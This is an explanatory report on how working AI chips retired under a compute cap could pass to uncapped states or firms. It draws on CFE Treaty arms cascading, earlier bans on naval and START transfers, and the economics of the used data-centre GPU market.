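# Leakage of retired AI chips to actors outside a compute cap

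## What is the worry about retired AI chips?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI computing power that a state or company may hold or use. Researchers have proposed such caps to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. Most of their proposals would apply the cap through AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. But a cap binds only those who accept it, and old chips still work after better ones come out. A state could therefore stay within its limit by handing its old chips to someone who has no limit.

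Suppose a country has agreed to hold no more AI computing power than it has today, and its data centres already use the whole allowance. One of its cloud companies wants to install 10,000 B200s, a chip Nvidia announced in 2024. To make room, the company must remove an equal amount of computing power from the country's count, or about 72,000 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. The company would still want the swap, because the new chips can do the same arithmetic on roughly a third of the electricity. But it would then own 72,000 working chips that it may not switch on. It could destroy them or sell them to a data-centre operator in a country outside the agreement. If it sold them, neither the seller nor the buyer would have broken any commitment. The capped country would have as much computing power as before, and the buyer's country would have gained all the computing power the seller gave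 up.

A retired chip here means a working or repairable chip that its owner has taken out of service. Leakage is the movement of chips, legally or illegally, from capped states to outsiders, meaning any state, company or group that the cap does not bind. It has a loose precedent in the 1990s, when richer NATO members passed surplus treaty-limited weapons to poorer ones, a practice called cascading.

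### AI chips and their generations

An AI chip multiplies and adds large grids of numbers very quickly. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A single H100, the Nvidia chip released between the A100 and the B200, would need well over a century to do that much computation, even running continuously at its full rated speed.

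So developers split the job across many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, takes thousands of chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee, spoke of hundreds of thousands and soon millions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the computing resources used for training have roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

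The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so they sit together in data centres, and the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. An H100 can pass data to its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's own connection, against 128 over the standard one. One Nvidia server holds eight B200s and draws about 14.3 kilowatts. Nvidia advertises that server's training speed for a cluster of 4,096 servers, or 32,768 chips, which would draw close to 60 megawatts. The parts themselves are small, and the board that carries eight B200s weighs 32 kilograms.

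Nvidia has announced a new generation of AI chips about every two years. The table shows the three generations that matter most here, in the versions that mount on server boards. The A100 specifications come from Nvidia (2021), the H100 specifications from Nvidia's H100 page, and the B200 specifications from its data sheet for the eight-chip B200 board.

| Chip | Year announced | Dense 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Maximum power | H100-equivalents |
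|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | 80 GB | 400 W | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 trillion | 80 GB | 700 W | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 trillion | 180 GB | 1,000 W | 2.3 |

The table lists dense speeds, which are half of Nvidia's headline numbers for the H100 and B200. The headline numbers assume sparsity, a technique in which software sets some of a model's values to zero so that the chip can skip them. The table halves them because much real work does not use sparsity. For the B200, the halved figure matches the dense speed that the research firm SemiAnalysis lists in *NVIDIA B200*.

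The B200 is about seven times as fast as the A100 and draws two and a half times the power, so it performs nearly three times as many operations per watt. Newer chips can also run faster by using less precise numbers with fewer bits. The H100 added an 8-bit floating-point format, and the B200 added a 4-bit one. Comparisons between generations can therefore mislead if they mix formats. Nvidia describes the H100's arithmetic units as up to six times faster than the A100's, but that figure seems to compare the H100 at 8 bits with the A100 at 16. With both at 16 bits, the ratio is 3.2.

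A mixed stock of chips is usually counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. Scher and colleagues set this at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes an A100 312/989 of an H100, or about 0.32. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), uses dense 8-bit operations instead but gets the same ratio, because both chips run twice as fast at 8 bits. Its list of smuggling cases therefore records one consignment of 400 A100s as about 126 H100-equivalents.

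The unit measures only speed, so it understates what old chips can do. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold as large a piece of a model as an H100 can, although it processes it more slowly. Scher and colleagues account for this in their draft treaty, which covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in speed or in memory. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s would exceed the memory threshold, even though fifty would still be within the speed threshold.

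### What a cap might count

A count cap limits the number of chips regardless of their performance, so one B200 counts the same as one A100. It would be the easiest kind of cap to check, since inspectors could mostly just count chips, but there is no clear example among published proposals. The nearest is a 2026 post on the blog Continuations, which suggests that the United States and China agree to restrict data centres of a gigawatt or more. That would count sites without specifying which chips they contain or how many. The proposal would also let countries that are far behind build more such centres to serve their own populations.

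A capacity cap limits the combined performance of all the chips a party holds, as in the example of the cloud company, so one B200 counts as much as seven A100s. The closest any government has come is the US Framework for AI Diffusion of January 2025, which limited exports of computing power to most of the world's countries. The US has since rescinded it, and it was one exporter's limit on what others could buy rather than an agreement by the parties to limit themselves. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2026, includes a related idea. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan considers cap-and-trade, a total limit with tradable permits, as a fallback for the chips in home computers if their production heads towards twice its current level.

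Most of the drafting effort has gone into training-run caps, which limit the computation used to train a single model but not the number of chips anyone owns. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example. It bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and calls for states to report where their large concentrations of advanced hardware are, but it doesn't limit how much of that hardware they own. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose the same 10^24 FLOP limit for new training runs, with mandatory approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

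Their draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Hardware at that limit cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A single board of eight B200s, at about 18 H100-equivalents, exceeds the limit. The rule does not cap a country's total capacity, since the country could keep as many chips as it could afford in monitored facilities.

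Some plans for slowing AI do not fit any of these categories. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that AI companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for building better models. A company under that rule would keep all its chips but change what it uses them for.

Whatever the measure, it matters whether the cap covers all the chips an owner holds or only those in use. If it covers only chips in use, the owner can unplug the old ones and put them in a warehouse. Under a cap on chips held, the warehoused ones count too, so the owner has to get rid of them. The treaty must then say which forms of disposal remove a chip from the owner's total, including whether a sale abroad does, and give inspectors a way to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI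 Development* (2025) describes a low-tech method in which international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that the declared ones do not leave.

### How a chip reaches an outsider

The simplest route is a lawful sale, in which the owner openly sells its old servers to a broker or directly to an operator abroad, with an export licence if one is required. A cap that does not mention transfers would still allow such sales.

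Chips can also move without a sale. A government might give surplus servers to an ally, or a multinational might ship them from a data centre in a capped state to its own subsidiary in a country outside the agreement. In the second case, the chips arguably still have the same owner, and whether the shipment is leakage depends on how the cap assigns chips to parties. If the cap counts the chips on a state's territory, it no longer covers them once they are shipped. A cap that counts the chips a state's companies own, wherever they are, would still cover them.

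The third route is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or allowed. Epoch AI, which studies the flow of banned chips into China, breaks this into two steps. First, someone gets the chips out of the legitimate supply chain, typically through a shell company or another intermediary. Then someone resells them in the country where they are not allowed. The routes can also combine. For example, a company in a capped state might lawfully sell its A100s to a broker in a second country, and the broker might then pass them to a third country without the first seller knowing.

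Renting computing power differs from leakage because no chip moves. A customer sends a job over the internet to a data centre in another country and gets the results back. Epoch AI therefore leaves rentals out of its smuggling estimates, which cover only hardware that physically entered China. A rented chip stays in its owner's count and within reach of the inspectors, and the owner can cut the customer off at any time. None of this is true once a chip has been shipped to someone outside the cap. Outsiders may well get a lot of AI work done on rented machines, and a cap may need rules for that, but those rules would deal with customers and what they run.

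### Evidence in the absence of a cap

No compute cap is in force as of December 2026, and none looks close. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, their agreement on AI was that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Two months earlier, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely and that there was room only for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. By then Trump had rejected a slowdown, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

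The people who want limits are not much more hopeful. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and proposes it only "to the extent this is possible". The November sequel covers voluntary measures at Anthropic and principles for legislation. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

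Nobody has observed a state under a compute cap disposing of its chips, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. The arms treaties of the 1990s are closest in form, because states accepted limits and had surplus weapons to get rid of. Tanks are a poor match for chips in other ways, partly because a new tank does not do the work of seven old ones, as a new chip can. The trade in used data-centre hardware involves the right goods but no cap, so it only shows what owners do when they are free to choose. Export controls on AI chips, and the smuggling that evades them, give some idea of how well a ban on transfers works when demand is strong. However, governments impose those controls to constrain a rival, and a government that has accepted a cap on itself might police its own sellers more or less strictly. The draft agreements address the problem directly. MIRI's version would put the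 transfer, decommissioning and destruction of chips under international oversight, but no state has yet had to obey such a clause or had a reason to evade it.

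## Where did surplus weapons go under earlier arms treaties?

The best-documented case of states getting rid of surplus weapons under a cap is the 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE Treaty). Its 22 signatories belonged to NATO or the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. These ceilings applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. Weapons stored in that area generally counted too, so a country couldn't comply just by putting its tanks in storage there. The treaty was a count cap, because a tank from the 1950s counted for as much as a new one.

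Both alliances started well above the limit on tanks. When the treaty was signed, NATO had 25,091 tanks, including those Germany had just inherited from the former East German army, and the Warsaw Pact had 33,191, according to *Reduction Years*, the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty's early years. Across all weapon types, NATO had to eliminate 12,914 items and the Eastern countries 34,665 by November 1995. Elimination mostly meant cutting the weapons up or smashing them, though some became museum pieces, firing-range targets or civilian machinery.

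Most of the surplus weapons under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) were scrapped. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons. But several thousand surplus weapons went to new owners, and the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands more outside the area the treaty covered before signing it.

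### Cascading inside NATO

Each alliance divided its ceilings into limits for each member. A country's reduction liability was the number of weapons it had to eliminate to get down to its limit. Article VIII allowed a country to lower its liability only if another member of the same alliance made up for it, either by adding the weapons to its own stock, if it had room under its limit, or by taking over the duty to eliminate the same number.

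Suppose country A has 5,000 tanks and a limit of 4,000, while its ally B has 2,000 tanks and a limit of 2,000. A has to eliminate 1,000 tanks, but it ships 100 of them to B and notifies the other parties that it now has only 900 to eliminate. B is now 100 over its limit, so it reports that it must eliminate 100 and scraps 100 of its oldest tanks. The alliance still eliminates 1,000 tanks and keeps 6,000, as it would have without the transfer, but B has replaced its 100 worst tanks with tanks from A.

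If B had started with 1,900 tanks, it could have kept its old ones as well, and the alliance would have stayed within its ceiling after eliminating only 900 tanks. Nassauer (1995), in *An Army Surplus*, a study of how Germany disposed of East German arms, notes that some actual recipients were below their limits beforehand, so cascading could substantially increase their holdings.

The final figures, which the Federation of American Scientists takes from a Pentagon report of August 1994, show four donors and six recipients.

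| Recipient | Donor | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | United States | 932 | 250 | 72 |
| Turkey | Germany | 85 | 187 | 131 |
| Turkey | Italy | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Greece | United States | 671 | 150 | 84 |
| Greece | Germany | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Greece | Netherlands | 169 | 0 | 171 |
| Spain | United States | 311 | 100 | 24 |
| Denmark | Germany | 110 | 0 | 0 |
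| Norway | Germany | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | United States | 0 | 136 | 0 |
| Portugal | United States | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Portugal | Germany | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Portugal | Netherlands | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2,450** | **1,274** | **482** |

Greece and Turkey together received 1,857 of the tanks, about three-quarters of the total. The United States, which had been 1,898 tanks over its limit, gave away 1,994, four-fifths of the total. The tanks it sent for destruction were 639 M-47s, a model from the early Cold War.

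NATO members had practical reasons to give surplus tanks to poorer allies. The donors saved the cost of destroying usable tanks, and the recipients got more modern equipment of the same types that their allies used. The U.S. statute behind the programme, *Transfer of Certain CFE Treaty-Limited Equipment to NATO Members*, lists its purposes as stronger NATO forces, more standardisation and a better distribution of defence burdens. It let the President transfer the weapons for free.

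The two main recipients were rivals, with open disputes over Cyprus and the Aegean Sea, and Nassauer warned that the deliveries could feed an arms race between two poor allies. The main suppliers, Germany and the United States, tried to manage this risk by dividing the equipment proportionally between the two recipients. The American statute also required the President to preserve the military balance in the Eastern Mediterranean, taking other NATO members' transfers into account. These measures may have kept the ratio between the two armies steady, but both armies still had better tanks after the disarmament treaty than before it.

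Turkey was also fighting Kurdish guerrillas of the PKK in its south-east. Nassauer's evidence here mostly concerns small arms from East German stocks rather than cascaded tanks. Germany gave Turkey 303,934 Kalashnikov rifles and at least 83 million rounds of ammunition, which Nassauer thought might well contribute to the war and to human rights violations there. The German government replied that Turkey had promised to use the weapons only for NATO defence, but the Turkish government considered fighting the PKK part of NATO's common task against terrorism. The CFE Treaty did not count rifles. It also excluded much of south-eastern Turkey, so a cascaded tank no longer counted if the army moved it into the excluded area.

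Still, cascading was not leakage as defined earlier, because every recipient had signed the treaty and had its own limit. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 1993 what limits applied to sending offensive weapons to Greece and Turkey, the government answered that the transfers had to fit within the CFE limits (Hansard, 1993). The equivalent for chips would be a capped state giving its A100s to another capped state, which then destroys even older chips.

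### What outsiders received

The treaty also let weapons leave the system altogether. Under Article III, a weapon did not count if it was awaiting export, or being refurbished for export, and was only temporarily in the area. The owner had to keep such weapons away from most of its declared military sites. If it reported an unusually high number for more than two years running, the other parties could ask it to explain. But Article III did not cap these exports or restrict who could buy the weapons. Article IX was stricter about weapons that had left service and were awaiting disposal, limiting each country to 1% of its holdings or 250, whichever was greater.

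In principle, a country couldn't avoid destroying weapons by exporting them. The number it had to destroy depended on what it had declared at signature or when the treaty came into force, whichever was higher, so selling a tank between those dates did not by itself reduce that number. In practice, countries had some flexibility because they had time to correct their first declarations and could mark weapons as intended for export. In March 1991 a senior German defence official expected to have to destroy 4,500 tanks. Germany eventually notified a commitment of 2,834, and Nassauer attributes the lower totals partly to these rules.

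Germany had more surplus weapons to sell than most countries because at reunification in October 1990 it took over roughly 2,342 tanks, 6,639 armoured vehicles, 2,465 artillery pieces and 1.2 million firearms from East Germany. It soon classed 98% of the tanks as surplus. The outgoing East German government had already tried to sell many of these weapons. In one of its last contracts, it offered an American arms dealer 1,200 T-55 tanks at $10,000 each and 200 newer T-72s at $200,000 each. The West German military halted these sales, and the dealers' contracts had an escape clause in case the licences were not granted, so the weapons were probably never delivered. By November 1991, 44 countries had asked Germany for weapons.

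Some surplus weapons went to Finland and Sweden, which were neutral and had not signed the CFE Treaty. *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (Bowers, Laurance and colleagues, 1995), a volume from the Bonn International Center for Conversion, lists deliveries to Finland of 100 T-72 tanks, 110 armoured infantry vehicles, 447 artillery pieces and 100,000 Kalashnikovs. Sweden took five T-72s and about 800 armoured carriers from the East German stock. It also acquired 160 used Leopard 2s, West Germany's own best tank.

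The two countries therefore received at least 265 tanks, compared with 2,450 that NATO members transferred among themselves. But Finland alone received nearly as many artillery pieces as all six cascading recipients combined. Germany reported exporting 459 pieces in 1992 and 1993, 447 of them to Finland. Weapons did leak outside the treaty, though these buyers caused little concern.

Germany sold Indonesia 39 East German naval vessels for about $13 million, which caused controversy on human rights grounds. Refurbishing them in a German yard was to cost another $314 million. The CFE Treaty did not cover warships, so the sale had no effect on Germany's limits. Smaller batches of patrol boats and other craft went to Tunisia, Malta, Cyprus, Jordan, Uruguay and the Baltic states.

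These numbers are less reliable than they look. Germany had an orderly bureaucracy and had inherited the weapons of another orderly state, yet its defence ministry gave parliament five different totals for the number of East German military installations it had taken over. The ministry's final figure for exported small arms was 408,215, but the individual deliveries it had already reported add up to more than 411,000. Nassauer suspected that the vagueness was deliberate. Outsiders could not reconstruct exactly what had existed at the start, so it was impossible to say how much had gone missing.

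In the Caucasus, weapons left government hands without being sold. The Soviet Union broke up a year after signing the treaty, and its successor states had to divide up both the weapons and the duty to destroy them. *Reduction Years* describes armed groups outside government control holding some of the equipment, while nobody claimed the rest. In December 1992 the new states together declared 1,789 fewer tanks and 819 fewer armoured vehicles to destroy than the Soviet Union had originally been obliged to. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, declared nothing to destroy even though they reported holding more than their limits. Part of the shortfall was equipment already wrecked in fighting, so it doesn't measure how much armed groups acquired.

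### The Soviet move beyond the Urals

The Soviet Union kept the largest group of weapons that avoided the limits of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Between January 1989 and the treaty's signing in November 1990, it moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. The Soviet delegate gave these figures in the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. About 8,000 of the tanks went to re-equip units in the eastern Soviet Union, and the other 8,400 went into storage.

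The Soviet Union moved more than thirteen times as many weapons beyond the Urals as NATO cascaded. The move also made them harder to track, because equipment there did not have to appear in the first declarations and inspectors had no right to count it. Since some units had given up all their treaty-limited weapons, the number of Soviet sites open to inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

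*The CFE Treaty*, a report to the US Congress, cites several reasons why the Soviet Union moved equipment out of Europe, including unilateral cuts, agreements to withdraw troops from Eastern Europe, and a wish in the defence establishment to avoid having to destroy the equipment. US officials had predicted that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 items, but more than half had left Europe before that requirement took effect. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*, the move broke no commitment, although NATO thought it contrary to the spirit of the talks.

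Western governments held up ratification until Moscow pledged in June 1991 to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces in the east by the end of 1995. This was about a quarter of what it had moved. The pledge was political, not legally binding, and NATO could check it only by satellite. The Jamestown Foundation reported that, as the deadline approached, Russia had destroyed or converted just 1,141 of the tanks and said it had no money for the rest. Russia finished destroying or converting the tanks in June 2003.

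A multinational that ships its old servers to a subsidiary outside a compute cap would be doing much the same thing as the Soviet Union. The Soviet case also shows that the problem can start while an agreement is still being negotiated. Negotiations over a cap take months or years, so everyone involved has time to see which holdings will soon be a liability and where they would not count toward the cap.

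The Soviet Union also tried reclassification. It reassigned some of the weapons that stayed in Europe to naval infantry, coastal defence and its nuclear missile forces, and argued that the treaty did not cover those services. NATO insisted that every tank in the area counted, whichever service held it. Moscow gave way on most of this and accepted a legally binding duty to offset 933 tanks, 972 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces in naval and coastal units. It kept an exception for 1,701 armoured personnel carriers in the missile forces.

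### Strings on resale

Most donors wanted some control over where their weapons went next. The American statute treated cascaded weapons as if the United States had sold them, even when it had given them away. Ordinary US arms-export law therefore applied, and under it a buyer needs the President's consent before passing a weapon on. The President also had to notify Congress at least 15 days before a transfer. Under *22 USC 2799c*, Congress received a yearly list of what the United States had sent to each country and of the transfers other members of both alliances had made under the treaty.

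German aid agreements had a similar clause, which barred Turkey from re-exporting weapons without Germany's written approval. Nassauer doubted that Turkey complied. Relief workers who had spent years in northern Iraq gave the impression that Kurdish militias there were using East German Kalashnikovs, possibly from Turkey. This is hearsay, and Nassauer presents it only as a possibility. Rifles are cheap, look much alike and are easy to move by the crate, so re-export clauses are hardest to enforce for them.

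Consent rules for heavy weapons could last for decades. In early 2022, more than thirty years after the East German army ceased to exist, Germany refused to let Estonia send Ukraine some D-30 howitzers that had come from East German stocks, according to Gray and Schlemmer's *Secret Services and the Arms Trade in German-Speaking Europe*. Estonia could have shipped the guns anyway, but that would have meant defying an ally.

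### Treaties that banned transfer

The CFE Treaty left room for exports, but earlier negotiators had chosen to ban them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. Article XVIII, in a text held by the National Library of New Zealand, barred each of them from disposing of a warship "by gift, sale, or any mode of transfer" if it might become a warship in a foreign navy. The ban covered transfers to any foreign power, so it ruled out cascading among the five as well as sales to outsiders.

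The London Naval Treaty of 1936 repeated the ban in Article 22 but exempted auxiliary vessels. Neither clause stopped the trade in new ships. The Washington treaty has a separate article about warships that a party's yards were building for other countries, so the negotiators clearly expected such work to continue. The bans prevented a limit on one navy from supplying another with cheap second-hand ships.

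The START agreements of 1991 and 2010, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also barred transfers to third states. Both made an exception for existing patterns of cooperation, which allowed the United States to keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain. The ban was less necessary here because neither side wanted to sell such weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already prohibited handing over nuclear warheads. Chemical weapons are a simpler case still because, as Bowers and colleagues point out, the Chemical Weapons Convention outlaws the whole category, so all existing stocks must be destroyed.

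Compliance with the naval ban was also easy to see, because a battleship that joined another fleet would have been harder to hide than a board of AI chips.

### Why some surplus left and some became scrap

Cost was a major reason to export surplus weapons rather than destroy them. In 1990 Germany had hardly any plants that could dismantle weapons in line with its environmental laws. Until it built them, it had to store and guard the weapons, using soldiers the army wanted elsewhere. A foreign buyer would pay for the transport and perhaps for the weapon itself. Bowers and colleagues call export "the cheapest but most dangerous method" of getting rid of surplus arms. German officials expected sales to bring in about 1.5 billion marks by 1997, roughly what they expected the dismantling to cost. Russia, by contrast, left thousands of tanks beyond the Urals for years because it could not afford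 to destroy them.

Germany met its obligations by scrapping the oldest items in each category, such as T-54 and T-55 tanks before T-72s. All 140 of the aircraft it had to destroy were older MiG-21s, while it kept more modern types in service, scheduled them for export or put off a decision. Newer weapons survived because they were easier to sell and possibly more expensive to destroy. Since the treaty counted items, scrapping a worn-out tank earned as much credit as scrapping a good one. Any cap that counts items gives owners who must get rid of a fixed number the same incentive to destroy the ones nobody wants and look for buyers for the others.

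Governments sometimes wanted the exports for their own sake. Sweden bought 120 new Leopard 2s from German industry for 1.2 billion marks alongside its cheap used equipment, and Indonesia ordered three new submarines from a German shipbuilder after getting its cheap ships. Manufacturers had mixed views, because a surplus tank could lead a customer to buy a new one later but could also replace a new order. American defence planners noted in 1995 that the arms industry was worried about lost sales and lower prices.

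Whether surplus weapons stayed among the parties depended mainly on who else had signed. NATO could pass surplus tanks between its members because the treaty covered both rich armies with too many modern tanks and poorer ones glad to replace their old tanks. The matching rule in Article VIII made it hard for these transfers to push the alliance above its ceiling. Exports to countries outside the treaty had no such rule, so a T-72 that went to Finland left the count for good, and Finland did not have to destroy a tank in exchange.

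German officials told members of parliament in 1991 that exports would become more difficult once the treaty was ratified, and the first large deliveries went out before then. Parliament paid little attention until October 1991, when harbour police in Hamburg seized 14 military items on their way to Israel, including two air-defence systems described in their papers as agricultural machines. The German foreign intelligence service had sent them. After that, the defence ministry had to report regularly on what it was doing with East German equipment, but it still delivered the seized weapons to Israel a year later.

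For small arms, at least, Germany eventually switched from mainly exporting its surplus to destroying it, according to BICC. Between 1990 and 2006, the German military destroyed 2,076,442 small arms and light weapons from its own stocks, all inside the country, although no CFE ceiling required it to.

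## What happens to data-centre chips when their first owner is done with them?

A cloud company with surplus AI chips often keeps using them. Chips are usually used first to train new models. When faster chips arrive, the owner can move the old ones to inference, which means running a finished model for users, and later to batch work, where nobody is waiting for the answer. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market report from a company that values collateral for lenders, traces this path for the A100, which was used for frontier training in 2021 and 2022, inference in 2023 and 2024, and lower-priority work after that.

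Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may keep old chips in use for longer. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for these models undercuts the assumption that each new Nvidia generation makes the last one obsolete. Ornn sells price data on computing power, so it has a stake in that market being active.

### Where a retired server goes

Some operators lease their chips, so the lessor decides what happens to them when the lease ends and has to find another user or a buyer. Barkr mentions a reported $2 billion Nvidia investment in the AI company xAI, made through a separate company that buys chips and leases them to xAI. Lenders can also end up with chips. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023, and the lenders could have sold the chips if it had defaulted.

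Owners who want to sell usually go through a disposal firm or a reseller. Philpot, marketing director of Luxor Technology, describes the trade from inside the industry in *Used GPUs for AI*. (GPU is the general name for the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes.) The largest cloud companies supply most of the used chips. Businesses that have given up on AI projects and Bitcoin miners who had branched out into AI also sell some. The main buyers are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Universities, smaller firms and companies in regions where new chips are hard to get also buy them.

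Marketplaces for used chips are newer. In July 2026 Compute Exchange, which until then had brokered rented computing power, opened one for used H100s and A100s (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). A buyer submits a request, and the company finds a supplier and helps with shipping and the transaction. It says requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. An order for 10,000 A100s would equal about 3,200 H100-equivalents, roughly 200 times what MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Compute Exchange has not said how many requests it has filled.

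Buyers prefer whole servers. Barkr's early transaction data suggest that eight-chip servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, because a single card is useless without a compatible machine. Chips made to mount on server boards are even harder to sell. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) quotes a forum user who had seen such A100s for as little as $2,500, "since most can't do anything with them". Philpot found a used board carrying eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or roughly $1,800 a chip. Breaking up a working server therefore tends to destroy value, although its ordinary memory and storage may be worth removing now that both are expensive.

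Shredding makes the most sense for storage drives, which may hold customers' data. An AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an owner has little security reason to destroy a working chip. Some disposal firms hold a responsible-recycling certificate called R2v3 and follow rules for wiping data. Neither Philpot nor Barkr estimates how many AI chips end up as scrap.

### Tests, warranties and records

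A "used" chip is sold as is, at the buyer's risk. A "refurbished" one has been tested by a reseller and may carry a warranty. Philpot puts the price difference for H100s at 15 to 25 percentage points. The tests vary by seller. Alta Technologies, a reseller of Nvidia servers, advertises multi-point inspections, and Compute Exchange advertises burn-in testing, or running a chip hard for a while to expose weak parts. IntuitionLabs points out that nobody has independently checked such claims.

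Warranties mostly end when the hardware is resold. The reseller ServerMonkey covers most of its servers for a year, but only for the original buyer. Alta gives 90 days on most listings and offers end users a three-year warranty that they can't pass on. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for its data-centre chips and asks owners to look up individual units through an online form.

Few records routinely follow a chip from owner to owner. IntuitionLabs advises buyers to consider a chip's documented running history, which suggests that sellers don't always have one. Lenders track chips most closely. According to Barkr, some loan agreements require equipment to report its status remotely so that the lender can confirm the chips are running. Lenders therefore have a reason to know where chips are while the debt lasts, but a reseller whose warranty covers only the first buyer has no similar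 reason to track a chip after that buyer sells it.

### When it pays to retire a working chip

An owner with spare electricity has little reason to switch off a working chip. If an A100, with its share of the server, networking and cooling, draws one kilowatt, its electricity costs ten cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. In September 2026 the cloud company RunPod was renting out A100s for $1.59 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs. That leaves $1.49 an hour to cover staff, space and other costs.

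The calculation changes when the data centre has no spare power. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, explains in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that keeping an old chip running then costs its owner whatever a new one could have earned with the same electricity. If the same A100 is rented every hour of the year, it earns about $13,900 per kilowatt that year.

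Two Nvidia figures indicate what new chips earn and what they cost. On the company's November 2026 earnings call, its finance chief Colette Kress used the example of a one-gigawatt AI data centre earning nearly $50 billion a year, or nearly $50,000 a kilowatt, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). In August, on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia put its own revenue from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, its newest generation, at about $40 billion, so the equipment costs roughly $40,000 a kilowatt.

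Replacing the A100 would bring in about $36,000 more a year and pay for the new equipment in 13 months. If the old chip sold for $8,000, the payback period would fall to less than 11 months. In general, replacement is profitable when the extra annual revenue per kilowatt, multiplied by the years the new chips will serve, exceeds their price minus the resale price of the old ones. A good resale price therefore makes owners slightly quicker to replace their chips.

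Nvidia's revenue example deserves some suspicion because Nvidia sells the new chips. If the new equipment earned only $25,000 a kilowatt, it would take about three and a half years to pay for itself, or nearly three if the old chip sold for $8,000, and many owners might wait. The example also assumes that new hardware fits in the old building. Philpot notes that Vera Rubin depends entirely on liquid cooling, and Barkr puts modern racks at 50 to 120 kilowatts each, more than conventional data centres were designed for. An owner of an older, air-cooled hall may have to rebuild it first, and may have little reason to switch off the A100s before then.

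### How long the chips last

The most useful failure data come from Meta's training run for its Llama 3 405B model. Philpot reports that 16,384 H100s ran for 54 days with 419 disruptions, of which 148 were chip failures. He converts this to an annual failure rate of about 9%. But 148 failures in 54 days is closer to 6% a year, and the higher figure probably includes faults in the chips' memory, which Meta recorded separately. At a constant annual rate of 6% to 9%, between 62% and 73% of the chips would still be working after five years.

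That estimate may be too pessimistic, since some chips that interrupted the run presumably went back into use after a reset or repair, and Meta was running them unusually hard on a single enormous job. It may also be too optimistic, because the H100s were fairly new and older ones might fail more often. Nvidia's A100 data sheet gives neither a failure rate nor an expected lifetime, and IntuitionLabs found no authoritative public figure for how long a data-centre chip lasts.

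Cloud services give a rougher measure of how long chips stay in use. Microsoft's Azure stopped renting out machines with Nvidia's K80, P40 and P100 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after those chips came out. It retired one line of V100 machines in September 2025, after about seven and a half years. The T4, a small inference chip from 2018, still rents for around 15 cents an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai, Philpot reports. These are product lifetimes, and individual chips may have had shorter ones. Azure could have installed some of its V100s years after the first, and the figures leave out chips that broke.

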